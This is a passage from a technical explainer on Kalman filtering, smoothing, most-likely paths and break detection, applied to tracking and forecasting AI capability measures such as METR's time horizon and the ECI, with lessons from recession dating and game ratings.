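Here growthₜ is the expected growth over a step, and qₜ is the variance of the process noise over that step. The first sum penalises distance from the readings, and the second penalises growth that differs from the drift. Both are quadratic, so the states have a joint Gaussian distribution, which peaks at its mean. The mean at each date is the smoothed estimate for that date, so the most likely path runs exactly through the smoothed estimates.

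In the running example, the most likely path is 72, 99, 118, 184 and 325 minutes. Each level is a compromise between that model's reading and the neighbouring levels. For GPT-5, the estimate for Claude Opus 4 plus the expected growth gives 178 minutes, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 minus the expected growth gives 183, and GPT-5's own reading is 214. Averaging these on the log scale with weights of 51%, 36% and 13% gives 184 minutes. This path is the same curve as the smoothed estimates, so it is no more realistic and is missing the same jumps.

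*Bellman filtering for state-space models* (Lange, 2020) shows that the Kalman filter is the continuous counterpart of Viterbi. Viterbi keeps a score for each state, but a continuous model needs a curve that gives the score of the best history ending at each possible level. In a linear-Gaussian model, the logarithm of that score is always a parabola. Its peak is the filtered estimate and its curvature is one divided by the filtered variance, so the estimate and variance together describe the whole curve.

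With other kinds of noise, the curve usually has no simple formula. One option is to divide the range of levels into a grid and run Viterbi, but with five latent states and 100 grid points for each, this needs ten billion scores per date. Lange's Bellman filter instead approximates the curve with a new parabola after each reading. In his simulations, it was about as accurate as the best simulation methods and used a fraction of the computation. Whole-History Rating, which rates players over time, also reports a most likely path for a model with non-Gaussian results.

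Outside linear-Gaussian models, the most likely path and the smoothed means typically differ, and the right choice between them again depends on the loss. *Maximum a Posteriori State Path Estimation* (Dutra, Teixeira and Aguirre, 2014) gives the usual choices for estimating a single number. The mean minimises the expected squared error, and the median minimises the expected absolute error. The mode is the limiting choice when all estimates more than a tiny distance from the truth count as equally wrong. A capability estimate that is 5% off is much more useful than one that is 50% off, which favours the mean or the median.

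Still, the most likely path makes it easy to use noise with heavier tails, which allows for occasional wild readings. Dutra and colleagues use Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom. If the measurement noise for Claude Opus 4.5 had that shape, with the same r as its squared scale, its correct reading of 320 minutes would again give 325. The mistyped reading of 3,200 minutes would give 399 instead of the Kalman filter's 811, because under the t-distribution a very large surprise starts to look like a bad reading.

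### Trend fits as most likely paths

Many ways of drawing a trend through data minimise the distance from the readings plus a penalty on bends in the trend. Each of them finds a most likely path, because the penalty is equivalent to a prior on how the pace changes. Suppose the readings are equally spaced, and let cₜ = xₜ₊₁ − 2xₜ + xₜ₋₁, which is the growth in one period minus the growth in the period before. If measurement noise is Gaussian with variance r, and these changes in growth are Gaussian with mean zero and variance q, the most likely path minimises

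the sum of (yₜ − xₜ)² + λ × the sum of cₜ², with λ = r/q

Economists call this the Hodrick–Prescott filter and use it to separate long-run growth from business cycles. It is linear and Gaussian, so its trend also consists of smoothed means. The customary λ for quarterly data is 1,600, which implies that the noise in the readings has a standard deviation 40 times that of the quarterly changes in growth. With noise of about 0.45 doublings, as in the running example, the growth rate would typically change by only 0.011 doublings per quarter from one quarter to the next. Over four years, that adds up to about 6% of the current pace. Using the customary λ in a tracker would therefore mean assuming a nearly constant pace before looking at the data.

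In 2009, Seung-Jean Kim and colleagues proposed ℓ1 trend filtering, which penalizes the absolute size of each change in growth instead of its square. The corresponding prior is the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The fitted trend consists of straight segments joined at kinks.

A third approach adds a fixed penalty for each break, regardless of its size. This gives piecewise-linear fits and corresponds to a prior in which the growth rate usually stays the same but occasionally takes a new value.

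This table compares three penalties using a single change in growth, measured with variance 1. Each fit chooses the estimated change u that minimises half the squared distance from the measured change plus a penalty. The penalties are u²/2, |u|, and a fixed 2 whenever u isn't zero.

| Measured change | Squared penalty | Absolute penalty | Cost per break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
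| 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |

The squared penalty halves every change but never removes one, because it barely penalizes very small changes. It therefore spreads a sudden acceleration over many periods. With the absolute penalty, even a small change has to improve the fit by enough to offset its penalty, so the trend stays straight when the evidence is weak. Of the three, only a fixed penalty per break leaves large changes at their measured size.

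The straight stretches in an ℓ1 fit result from reporting the posterior mode, so a kink doesn't show that the pace changed only on that date. Under a Laplace prior, the probability that the pace stays exactly the same is zero. For the measured change of 0.8, the posterior mode is 0, but the mean is 0.39 and the probability that growth rose is 70%. The smoothed means for the same model and data would bend a little at every date.

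Viterbi's answer in the two-regime example also results from a penalty per break. In natural logarithms, the penalty for switching to fast progress in quarter 2 is 1.16 larger than the penalty for staying slow in quarters 2 and 3. Each large gain is 0.7/0.4 times as probable under fast progress as under slow, which offsets 0.56 of that difference. Two large gains offset 1.12, slightly less than the full 1.16.

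The penalty for a break is harder to set if the growth rate can take any new value. With a 5% chance of a break in each period, the penalty is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9 before including the prior on the break's size. If all sizes within a range are equally probable, the density of each is one divided by the width of the range, so the penalty increases by the logarithm of the width. Expressing growth per year instead of per month makes the width twelve times as large and adds ln 12 = 2.5. A change of units could therefore remove a break from the most likely path. Averaging over the possible sizes before comparing the histories avoids this problem.

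Another option is to fix the number of breaks in advance. Mösching and colleagues describe a method that finds the most likely path through regimes with a given number of segments. A straight-line trend can also be fitted with exactly one break, as in the fit that dates a faster rise in the ECI from 2024. Such a fit will always give a best date for the break, even if the pace never changed.

### Changing the scale

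The most likely path also depends on the scale used for the latent state. In the running example, the posterior for the last date is Gaussian in doublings, with its mean, median and mode all at 325 minutes. If the tracker computes the density of the same posterior in minutes, the mode falls to 308, the mean rises to 334 and the median stays at 325. One doubling covers far more minutes at a high level than at a low one, so the same probability is spread over more minutes at the top, which lowers the density there.

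The shift is larger for a whole path. The most likely path in minutes ends at 291, below the most likely value for the last date on its own. The change of scale lowers the density of high levels at every date, and because the levels are correlated, lower values at earlier dates also lower the final value. Adding more dates to the path would usually lower the final value further.

Only a nonlinear change of scale, such as taking logarithms, moves the mode of a continuous level. Converting minutes to hours multiplies every level by the same number, so it doesn't affect which level is most likely. Renaming or renumbering regimes also changes nothing, because regimes have probabilities instead of densities. A tracker that publishes a most likely path for a continuous level should state the scale on which it found the peak. Logarithms suit time horizons because the random-walk model is already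 defined on that scale.

### Changing the time step

With regimes, the most likely path is sensitive to the length of the time step instead. Suppose the tracker in the two-regime example allows progress to turn fast at the start of any month, while keeping the chance of a change over a whole quarter at 0.2. Each quarter's gain depends on the regime in its last month. "Never fast" still has a probability of 0.334, but the 0.320 for a change in quarter 2 is now divided among its three months, at 0.115, 0.106 and 0.099. The Viterbi path is still "never fast", but it is now almost three times as likely as the best alternative, when before the two were nearly tied. With daily steps, it would be about 85 times as likely.

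The smoothed probabilities at the end of each quarter remain 0.20, 0.52 and 0.67, so the evidence for fast progress hasn't weakened. A finer calendar only divides the probability of fast progress among more starting dates. Grouping histories that start in the same quarter before comparing them would undo this effect, but the answer would then depend on the choice of groups.

In continuous-time models, the most likely path can also depend on how a tracker approximates movement between dates. Dutra and colleagues study a state x that drifts away from zero at a rate of tanh(x), an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, with random noise added. The state starts near zero, and a single noisy measurement at time 5 gives 1.5. They divide the interval into steps and find the most likely path in three ways. As the steps get shorter, the exact movement probabilities and the trapezoidal scheme, which averages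 the drift at the two ends of each step, produce paths that converge to the same curve. The Euler scheme, which uses only the drift at the start of each step, converges to a different one.

Both schemes approximate the same process, but their most likely paths mean different things as the time step shrinks towards zero. Euler's gives the path produced by the most likely sequence of random shocks. The trapezoidal scheme gives the most likely path of the state itself, which also depends on whether the drift amplifies or dampens small differences. In this example, the drift pushes neighbouring paths apart fastest when the state is near zero, so less probability remains close to any one path there. Only the trapezoidal scheme accounts for this. According to *Maximum a Posteriori Joint State Path and Parameter Estimation* (2017), Euler's is the most popular scheme.

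The two limits coincide when the drift is constant or changes linearly with the state, as in the random walk with drift and the wandering slope. They can differ in a model where progress leads to faster progress, for example if AI systems speed up AI research once they pass a certain level of capability. The drift would then rise steeply around that level, and a tracker that used the Euler scheme would publish the path of the most likely shocks instead of the most likely path of capability.

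## Dating a change in the pace of progress

When a tracker's readings start to run above the old trend, it is often much easier to tell whether the pace of progress has changed than when it changed. In the two-regime example, the probability that progress had switched to the fast regime by quarter 3 was 0.67. Given that it had, the probabilities that the switch came in quarters 1, 2 and 3 were 0.30, 0.48 and 0.22, so even someone sure of the change would have had little idea of its date.

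A filter can flag a possible change in pace as results arrive. If the pace can change only once, the increase in the smoothed probability of fast progress from one date to the next is the probability that the change happened between them. The most likely path gives one date, or none, as in the two-regime example, and does not show how close other paths were in probability.

### An alarm from the filter

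The simplest alarm goes off when a reading exceeds the filter's prediction by more than a set number of expected standard deviations. At a threshold of 1.64, a filter with the right settings raises a false alarm on 5% of readings. The running example has about five readings a year, so the tracker would raise at least one false alarm in 24% of years even if the pace never changed.

Suppose the pace doubles just after a reading, and later readings arrive every 68 days with the example's average measurement noise. The surprises grow at first as the filter falls further behind.

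| Reading after the change | Average surprise, in standard deviations | Chance of an alarm at 1.64 | Chance of an alarm at 2.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 22% | 7% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 40% | 17% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 51% | 26% |
| At least one of the three | – | 77% | 43% |

The stricter threshold cuts false alarms to about 5% of years, but it would still miss a doubling of the pace more than half the time after almost seven months. More frequent or more precise readings would reduce both false alarms and misses. An alarm also doesn't show when the change happened, which may have been several readings earlier.

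### Simulated accelerations

Ho and colleagues tested a different detector, which fits a line with one break to the whole series. They simulated models whose capability grows steadily until a chosen date and faster afterwards, while the difficulty of new benchmarks keeps growing at the old pace. In a typical setup, 600 models appear over ten years and each is scored on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. Using only the scores, the detector estimates capabilities with the ECI equation, then fits the broken line mainly to the frontier models, choosing both the slopes and the date of the break. It raises an alarm if the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one exceeds a threshold.

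At the baseline noise level, the detector found a doubling of the pace within two to three months when all models sped up. On average, these universal accelerations took 27% less time to detect than those affecting only a quarter of models. Noise had the largest effect, and raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long.

That figure is close to what a simple rule predicts. If readings arrive at a steady rate, the standard error of a slope is proportional to the noise divided by the 1.5th power of the time covered. With eight times the noise, it therefore takes 8^(2/3) = 4 times as long to reach the same precision. Early alarms are unreliable because, by the same rule, a slope measured over three months is eight times as uncertain as one measured over a year.

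The same rule does not hold for the size of the acceleration. Speeding up fourfold adds three times as much growth as speeding up twofold, so by that rule the detector should take only about half as long. Ho and colleagues were surprised to find little difference. A possible reason is that the simulation discards scores below 5% and above 95%. After a large acceleration, new models would soon score above 95% on most of the benchmarks, leaving the detector with less data.

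The published account is also unclear about the settings. The main text describes accelerations of 2, 4 and 8 times, affecting 25% or 100% of models, whereas the appendix lists accelerations of 2.5 and 5 times, affecting 10% or 100% of models. The detection times are best read as rough indications.

### What an alarm is worth

Ho and colleagues also ran the detector on simulated histories with no acceleration. It gave a false alarm in 38% of them on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window.

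How much such an alarm should change a reader's mind depends on two further numbers. Assume that the prior probability of a doubling during the window is 10%, and that the detector would catch 90% of doublings. Both numbers are assumptions for illustration, because the simulations report how long detection takes instead of the share of accelerations that the detector finds. The probability of a real doubling after an alarm is then

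(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.38) = 0.21

The alarm roughly doubles the probability of a real acceleration, but a false alarm is still almost four times as likely. The probability of a real acceleration would be 42% with the lowest false-alarm rate (14%) and 16% with the highest (54%). Under the same assumptions, the absence of an alarm is more informative, because it lowers the probability from 10% to under 2%.

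A second alarm from a detector with the same error rates would raise the probability to 38% if its errors were independent of the first detector's. Errors are rarely independent between two capability indices, because the indices cover many of the same models and often the same kinds of task. A single model that happens to suit those tasks can trigger an alarm on both. Ho and colleagues recommend using their detector to flag possible accelerations for closer study, and suggest that sequential testing methods, which allow for repeated checks, might produce fewer false alarms.

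### The break of 2024

The detector placed a break in April 2024 when applied to real data from 2023 onwards, although a figure caption in the paper gives the month as March. The frontier rose by 0.352 per year on the paper's scale before the break and 0.689 per year after it. The ratio is 1.95, just under the paper's threshold of 2, so the detector raised no alarm. The threshold is a poor guide for a result this close to it, because even a very precise detector would estimate a ratio below 2 about half the time if the true ratio were exactly 2.

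Ho and colleagues dated the supposed break in hindsight. They show that a straight line fitted at the start of September 2024, five months after the break, would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Adding their sparse data from 2019 to 2022 moves the break to mid-2024 and lowers the ratio to about 1.7. They compare this result with a possible shift in 2024 that Kwa and colleagues had noticed in METR's time horizon, from doubling every seven months to every four, a ratio of 1.75.

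A break in April is puzzling if reasoning models caused the acceleration, because OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview, that September. The break may come early because the fitted line is continuous, so it can change slope but can't jump. Capability did jump between June 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81 on the scale of Ho and colleagues, and September, when o1-mini had 2.16. That is nearly eight months' average progress in under three months. A continuous line can best approximate such a jump by steepening before it happens.

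For evenly spread readings without noise, the size of the error has a simple formula. Let the series cover T months on each side of the change, let J be the size of the jump, and let g be the extra growth that a steeper slope adds over the T months afterwards. The best-fitting line then bends too early by

T × J / (2J + g)

With T = 18 months and J = g, the bend comes six months early. If capability jumps but the slope stays the same (g = 0), the bend comes nine months early, halfway between the start of the series and the jump, and the fit shows an acceleration that didn't happen. A line that bends downwards nine months after the jump fits equally well, so small errors in the data would determine whether the tracker reported an acceleration or a slowdown.

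Epoch AI allowed for a jump when it returned to the question in April 2026. It compared eight curves:

- a single straight line
- separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models
- a line that could bend once if the data justified it
- five smooth curves, from one slightly steeper than a line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date

It fitted them to four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

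Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured its errors over the next six months, added one more observation and repeated the process. It then removed observations in turn to see whether the ranking of the curves changed. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly because more frequent releases can look like faster progress.

Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. This is good evidence that the pace changed, but it dates the change only indirectly, because the fit divided the models by Epoch AI's labels and did not estimate a break date. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures, and a smooth curve has no break date. Longer use of reinforcement learning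 and more computing per answer arrived over the same months as reasoning, so the label may stand for several causes.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and the single straight line predicted its scores best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't emphasised. Programming and mathematics, by contrast, have answers that a computer can check, which makes them easy to train on. The acceleration may therefore be narrower than the ECI suggests. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change of pace.

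METR's data give a similar date, but weaker evidence that there was a break at all. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* noted a visible kink once older models were included, but left out a broken line because the computation took too long. A later refit, which also modelled the errors in human task times, included one and put the break in early 2024, with a slope of 0.41 before and 3.14 after. The broken and straight lines fitted almost equally well. When the refit combined them to predict held-out results, the broken line received 64% of the weight, which measures its usefulness in the combined prediction, not the probability of a break.

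The slopes in that refit differ by a factor of nearly eight, compared with less than two in the analysis by Ho and colleagues. Two analyses can therefore agree on when the pace changed but disagree widely about how much it changed.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) models the same period as two overlapping S-curves, one for the underlying models and one for reasoning. Growth in the first peaked just after o1-preview appeared, and the second then became the main source of growth. The paper attributes the rapid progress of 2024 and 2025 to one breakthrough and predicts that capability will level off soon unless another follows. It judges its curves by how closely they match the data used to fit them, which is a weaker test than Epoch AI's because a more flexible curve will usually match better. It also assumes that progress levels off without further breakthroughs, so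 the predicted plateau partly follows from that assumption. The ECI frontier showed no sign of a plateau by June 2026.

### A jump, a faster pace or a different measure

Only later readings can show whether capability jumped once or began growing faster. The gap above the old trend stays constant after a jump but keeps widening if the pace has risen. This problem arose with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. In the model's safety report, Anthropic fitted a line with one break to its own version of the ECI, which uses internal benchmark results. Growth was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast after the break as before, depending on which of three dates Anthropic chose for it. The lowest ratio came from placing the break at Claude Opus 4.5, for which *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives growth of 15.5 points a year before the break and 28.8 after.

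Most of that range can come from a single score. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year. If that lead built up over five months, growth had doubled; if over two, growth was 3.6 times as fast. If it was a one-off jump, the underlying pace hadn't changed. The score of a frontier model released six months later could help distinguish these explanations, since it would be about 5.8 points above the old trend after a jump but 12.8 points above it if the doubled pace continued.

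The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was of limited help in dating the change. In figures quoted in a discussion of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic placed it 1.0 point above the old trend, within the error bars. A commenter took this as a sign that Mythos Preview hadn't sped up Anthropic's research much. But Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview, so it didn't move the frontier. Its score shows that Anthropic could still release a model on the old trend, but not where the company's best model would have scored.

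Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as the greatest uncertainty in its result and said it didn't know whether the trend would continue. It also repeated the estimate at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break at first. Anyone tracking capabilities can do the same to estimate their method's false-alarm rate on real data, by calculating the share of past releases that raised an alarm and then fell back to the trend. This estimate is rough when there are only a few past releases.

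A change in the measure can also look like a change of pace. Re-testing unchanged models, as METR did when it replaced its tasks, separates that effect from real progress. The two are harder to separate if companies start training towards a benchmark, because the benchmark stays the same while its relation to wider capability changes. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing recent benchmarks that companies had publicised with ones they hadn't. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the publicised set, equivalent to less than three months of average progress, and random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences as large. This result is reassuring about the level of the index but less informative about the date of a break, because the comparison pooled models from different dates.

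The same test runs can show a break in the trend on one measure and none on another. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) evaluated how well models design experiments and interpret the results, using eight AI research tasks that human experts also attempted. One measure, the compute multiplier, compares how much computing a model and the best expert need to reach the same score. The other compares their final scores, regardless of how quickly they reached them.

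To look for a break, Jaffe and Sherburn fitted separate lines before and after each model's release and chose the date where two lines most improved the fit over one. Searching over many dates will always find some improvement, so they repeated the search on 3,000 artificial series with no break. For the compute multiplier, the improvement was larger than in nearly all of those series. The best date was the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, after which the doubling time fell from 14.0 months to 3.0. For final scores, the same date gave the largest improvement, but it was unremarkable (p = 0.12), and a single line with a doubling time of 14.6 months was adequate.

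Both results could be right. Between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold, from 0.28 to 2.30, while the final score relative to the experts rose from 0.70 to 1.14. Scores tend to improve slowly late in a research task, so a model that ends slightly ahead of the expert may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier. Anyone reporting an acceleration "in research ability" would need to specify which of these two measures they mean.

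To gauge how uncertain the date is, Jaffe and Sherburn redrew the tasks and runs at random 1,000 times and searched for the break again each time. The break fell on 11 December 2025 in 48% of the draws, on the release of GPT-5.4 in another 20%, and on other nearby releases in most of the rest. These shares are closer to a smoother's output than a single date would be, though they aren't posterior probabilities. The 95% interval for the later doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months when the date is allowed to vary and 2.3 to 4.8 months when it is fixed, so most of the uncertainty about the new pace comes from the tasks and runs rather than the date.

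### Lessons from recession dating

Economists have dated changes of regime for much longer, and they can check their dates against an official record. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) decides when recessions began and ended. It waits until the evidence is clear, so since 1980 it has announced the start of a recession 4 to 12 months late and the end 8 to 21 months late.

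In 1989 the economist James Hamilton applied a two-regime model to the growth of American output. The quarters in which his smoothed probability of recession exceeded one half closely matched the committee's recession dates. This showed that the model could date past recessions using later data, but left open whether it could have detected them at the time.

Chauvet and Piger, in *Identifying Business Cycle Turning Points in Real Time*, examined what a regime-switching model would have indicated at each date over forty years. The model identified turning points close to the official ones, identified both the starts and the ends of recessions faster than the committee that sets the official dates, and produced few false alarms. For a stricter comparison, in *A comparison of the real-time performance of business cycle dating methods* (2005), they assembled employment, industrial production,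 sales and income figures as they stood before later revisions, because revised figures would have given the model information that nobody had at the time.

*Dating Business Cycle Turning Points* also reconstructs the conclusions economists would have drawn from the data first released at each date. It finds that waiting for one more quarter of output figures, or one more month of monthly indicators, reduces the risk of misclassifying a turning point. This is fixed-lag smoothing applied to detecting turning points. A capability tracker could likewise report a possible acceleration at once and confirm it only after one or two more frontier releases. At the release spacing in the running example, each additional release would add more than two months to the wait.

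The economic results probably overstate how well a capability tracker would do. Recessions recur, so economists can estimate how long each regime lasts and how often a detector is wrong. They also have several indicators every month, and growth usually turns negative in a recession, which makes the two regimes easy to tell apart. AI progress has had perhaps two or three candidate breaks since 2023, all from a fast pace to a faster one, and no committee has settled their dates. A capability tracker can copy the economists' test by rerunning its detector on the scores as first published, but there are few real changes of pace for estimating how often the detector is right.

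## Forecasting from a tracked estimate

A forecast needs an estimate of capability today and an expected pace from today onwards. The filter already has both. Forecasting simply repeats its prediction step over a longer gap, with no reading at the end to correct the result. If the newest estimate is m with variance V, then h days later:

forecast of the state = m + d × h

variance of the state = V + q × h

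variance of a new reading = V + q × h + r

In the running example, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is 8.346 on the log₂ scale, with a variance of 0.114. After 180 days, the forecast is 8.346 + 180/131 = 9.720, or 843 minutes. The variance grows to 0.114 + 0.162 = 0.276, which gives a 95% range of about 410 to 1,720 minutes for the underlying state. A measured horizon also contains measurement noise, so checking the forecast against new readings requires a wider range. If the noise is as large as in Claude Opus 4.5's reading, 95% of new readings should fall between about 300 and 2,340 minutes.

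Starting from the smoothed estimate would give the same forecast, because the filtered and smoothed estimates are equal at the newest date. Smoothing can improve a forecast only indirectly, by helping to estimate the drift, q and r.

The same formulas give the probability of having passed a threshold by a given date. For a horizon of 40 hours, a working week, the probability in the running example is 5% after about 250 days, 50% after 378 and 95% after 550. The 5% and 95% points are ten months apart, even though these figures treat the drift as known.

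### Uncertain drift

If the drift is wrong by a small amount per day, the forecast is wrong by h times that amount after h days. The variance from this source therefore grows with the square of time, while the variance from process noise grows only in proportion to time. An error in the drift also affects the starting estimate, because the filter used the drift to reach it. In the running example, this has the same effect as another 109 days of forecasting. If s is the standard deviation of the drift per day, the full variance is

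V + q × h + s² × (h + 109)²

The straight-line version of the Bayesian refit in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* has a doubling time of 4.3 months (131 days), with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. That interval implies an s of about 0.0006 doublings per day.

| Days ahead | Forecast, hours | 95% range, drift known | 95% range, drift uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 8.7 | 4.8–16 | 4.7–16 |
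| 180 | 14 | 6.9–29 | 6.6–30 |
| 365 | 37 | 15–92 | 14–101 |
| 730 | 258 | 78–851 | 64–1,034 |

Uncertainty about the drift contributes 10% of the variance after 180 days and 26% after two years. These shares are probably too low, because the 3.7-to-5.1-month interval assumes a constant pace and exact human task times. A tracker that estimated the drift from the five readings alone would forecast about 990 minutes after 180 days, with a range of 250 to 3,900.

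A change of pace would matter even more. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. If growth in the frontier's time horizon had sped up by the same factor from the release of Claude Opus 4.5, the 180-day forecast would be 33 hours instead of 14, which is outside the range in the table. METR's estimate comes from a different index and includes unreleased models, so it doesn't apply directly to the time horizon. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also reports METR's finding that AI's contribution to the speed-up had grown over time, which is a reason to doubt that drift is constant.

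Errors in the human task times affect the estimated level of the time horizon more than its growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through METR's analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the example's drift, that would shift every crossing date by about five months. The check couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also bias the doubling time.

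### METR's readings from 2026

METR's later readings give a rough test of these forecasts. The 12-hour reading for Claude Opus 4.6 was above the filter's prediction of about 8 hours but inside its 95% range of 4.5 to 14. In the spring, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a reading of at least 16 hours. The forecast for four months after Claude Opus 4.5 was about 10 hours, with a 9% chance of a state above 16. If the pace had been 1.9 times as fast, the forecast would have been 18 hours. Together, the two readings are modest evidence that the drift was too low.

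The forecast starts from horizons that METR published before its March correction, which complicates the comparison. The correction lowered horizons by at most 20%. If it had lowered all five starting readings by that much, the forecasts would have been about 6.4 and 8.2 hours, further below the new readings. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the Mythos result is weak evidence of how far that model exceeded the forecast.

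METR changed the measure again in November 2026, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. A forecast of the time horizon on software tasks shouldn't be read as a forecast for work like designing evaluations.

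The relation between human time and difficulty for AI may not be constant either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks using a flexible curve instead of a straight line. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and was close to linear in the logarithm of human time elsewhere. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A drift estimated partly from models with horizons between 2 and 30 minutes could be too high for later models. The readings in the running example all lie above that range, but its drift comes from a longer series that includes earlier models.

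### Forecasting from a single path

The most likely path gives a different forecast when the state is a regime. In the two-regime example, the probability that progress is fast in quarter 3 is 0.67. A slow trend turns fast with probability 0.2, so the probability of fast progress in quarter 4 is 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.2 = 0.73. The chance of a large gain is then

0.73 × 0.7 + 0.27 × 0.4 = 0.62

The Viterbi path is slow in all three quarters. If we treat it as the truth, the probability of fast progress in quarter 4 is only 0.2, and the probability of a large gain is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.46. A large gain is then less likely than not, although the tracker's own model implies that it is more likely than not.

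Forecasting from a different single path has the same problem, because it still discards the probability of the other paths. Posterior decoding gives the path slow, fast, fast. Fast progress never slows down in this example, so a forecast from that path would put the chance of a large gain at 0.70. The error shrinks slowly for quarters further ahead, because the starting regime matters less. For quarter 5, the chance of a large gain is 0.64 over all paths and 0.51 from the Viterbi path.

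For a continuous level with Gaussian noise, the most likely path ends at the filtered estimate, so it gives the right central forecast but not the variance V needed for a range. The most likely path also depends on the scale used. In minutes, it ends at 291 instead of 325, which would lower the 180-day forecast from 843 minutes to about 750.

### Tests on Go, chess and football

Game players, whose strength also changes over time, provide a much larger test than AI models because millions of their games are recorded. Coulom compared six rating methods in *Whole-History Rating* (2008), using games from KGS, an internet Go server. Whole-History Rating assumes that each player's strength follows a random walk, and finds the most likely path for every player given all the games so far. After each new game, it re-estimates the complete histories of the two players, and after every 1,000 games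 it updates everyone's.

Coulom tuned each method on about 727,000 games and then tested it on 2.33 million later games. The score was the share of games that the higher-rated player won.

| Method | How it uses past games | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-History Rating | All games, with changing strength | 55.79% |
| Decayed history | All games, with less weight on old ones | 55.70% |
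| Bayeselo | All games, with fixed strength | 55.67% |
| TrueSkill | Keeps a rating and a variance | 55.54% |
| Glicko | Keeps a rating and a variance | 55.52% |
| Elo | Keeps only a rating | 55.12% |

Whole-History Rating correctly predicted about 6,300 more winners than Glicko and 2,800 more than the fixed-strength method. Coulom estimates that a difference of 0.09 percentage points is enough for 95% confidence, so even Whole-History Rating's narrow lead over decayed history just meets that threshold.

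Glicko and TrueSkill are only approximate filters, so comparing them with a smoother doesn't show that smoothing forecasts better than filtering. They store a separate variance for each player and ignore the correlations between players' errors. Suppose two newcomers play many games against each other and nobody else. Their results show that they are about equally strong, but not how strong they are. If one then beats several established players, both ratings should rise, but Glicko raises only the winner's.

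An exact filter for all the players together would store those correlations and raise both ratings. At the newest date, it would agree with an exact smoother, because both would have the same posterior. Whole-History Rating has an advantage because it recovers correlations that the faster methods drop. Bayeselo's results support this explanation. It treats each player's strength as fixed, even for beginners who improved greatly, yet it predicted better than Glicko and TrueSkill.

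The test doesn't favour the most likely path over the posterior mean either. Coulom notes that the posterior is nearly Gaussian, so the two must be close. The score only counts whether the favourite won, so it can't show whether a method's probabilities were accurate.

Errors in a capability index are linked in a similar way. If a new model's results show that a benchmark was harder than it seemed, every older model that did well on that benchmark should get a higher score. A tracker that updates only the newest model's score would leave the older scores too low.

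In *TrueSkill Through Time* (2007), Dangauthier, Herbrich and colleagues extended TrueSkill so that later games could revise earlier ratings. If one player beats another who later turns out to be very strong, the winner's past rating rises. The method passes forwards and backwards through the years until the estimates stop changing. Dangauthier and colleagues applied it to 3.5 million chess games played between 1850 and 2006.

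The result is useful mainly for describing the past. Bobby Fischer didn't play between 1972 and 1992, and the uncertainty about his strength is largest in the middle of that gap, because his 1992 rematch against Boris Spassky reduces it for the later years. Players' ratings are also more uncertain at the end of the record, where a forecast has to start, than in the middle of a career, because no later games constrain them.

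Dangauthier and colleagues claim better predictive power for a change in their model of the games. Adding a separate estimate of each player's ability to force a draw raised the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the actual results from 32% to 35%. They chose the settings on the same games, and the comparison wasn't between filtering and smoothing.

Duffield and colleagues provide the clearest example of the different uses of smoothing and filtering. They used smoothing to fit the settings of their models on three years of matches, then filtered through the following year to predict each result. They scored the predictions by the average negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better, and guessing one third for each of win, draw and loss scores 1.10.

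In chess, a version of Elo that allows draws scored 1.001 in the test year, and the extended Kalman filter scored 0.972. Both had scored about 0.80 on the training years, so a good fit to past results was a poor guide to the size of future errors. In English football, the gap between the two methods was smaller, at 0.973 and 0.965. Using the number of goals instead of win, draw or loss improved the score to between 0.950 and 0.954, a bigger gain than switching from Elo to a Kalman filter. In tennis, nearly all the methods did equally well, with most scoring about 0.636. The exception was TrueSkill2, which scored 0.668, and Duffield and colleagues suspect that the fitting procedure found poor settings for it.

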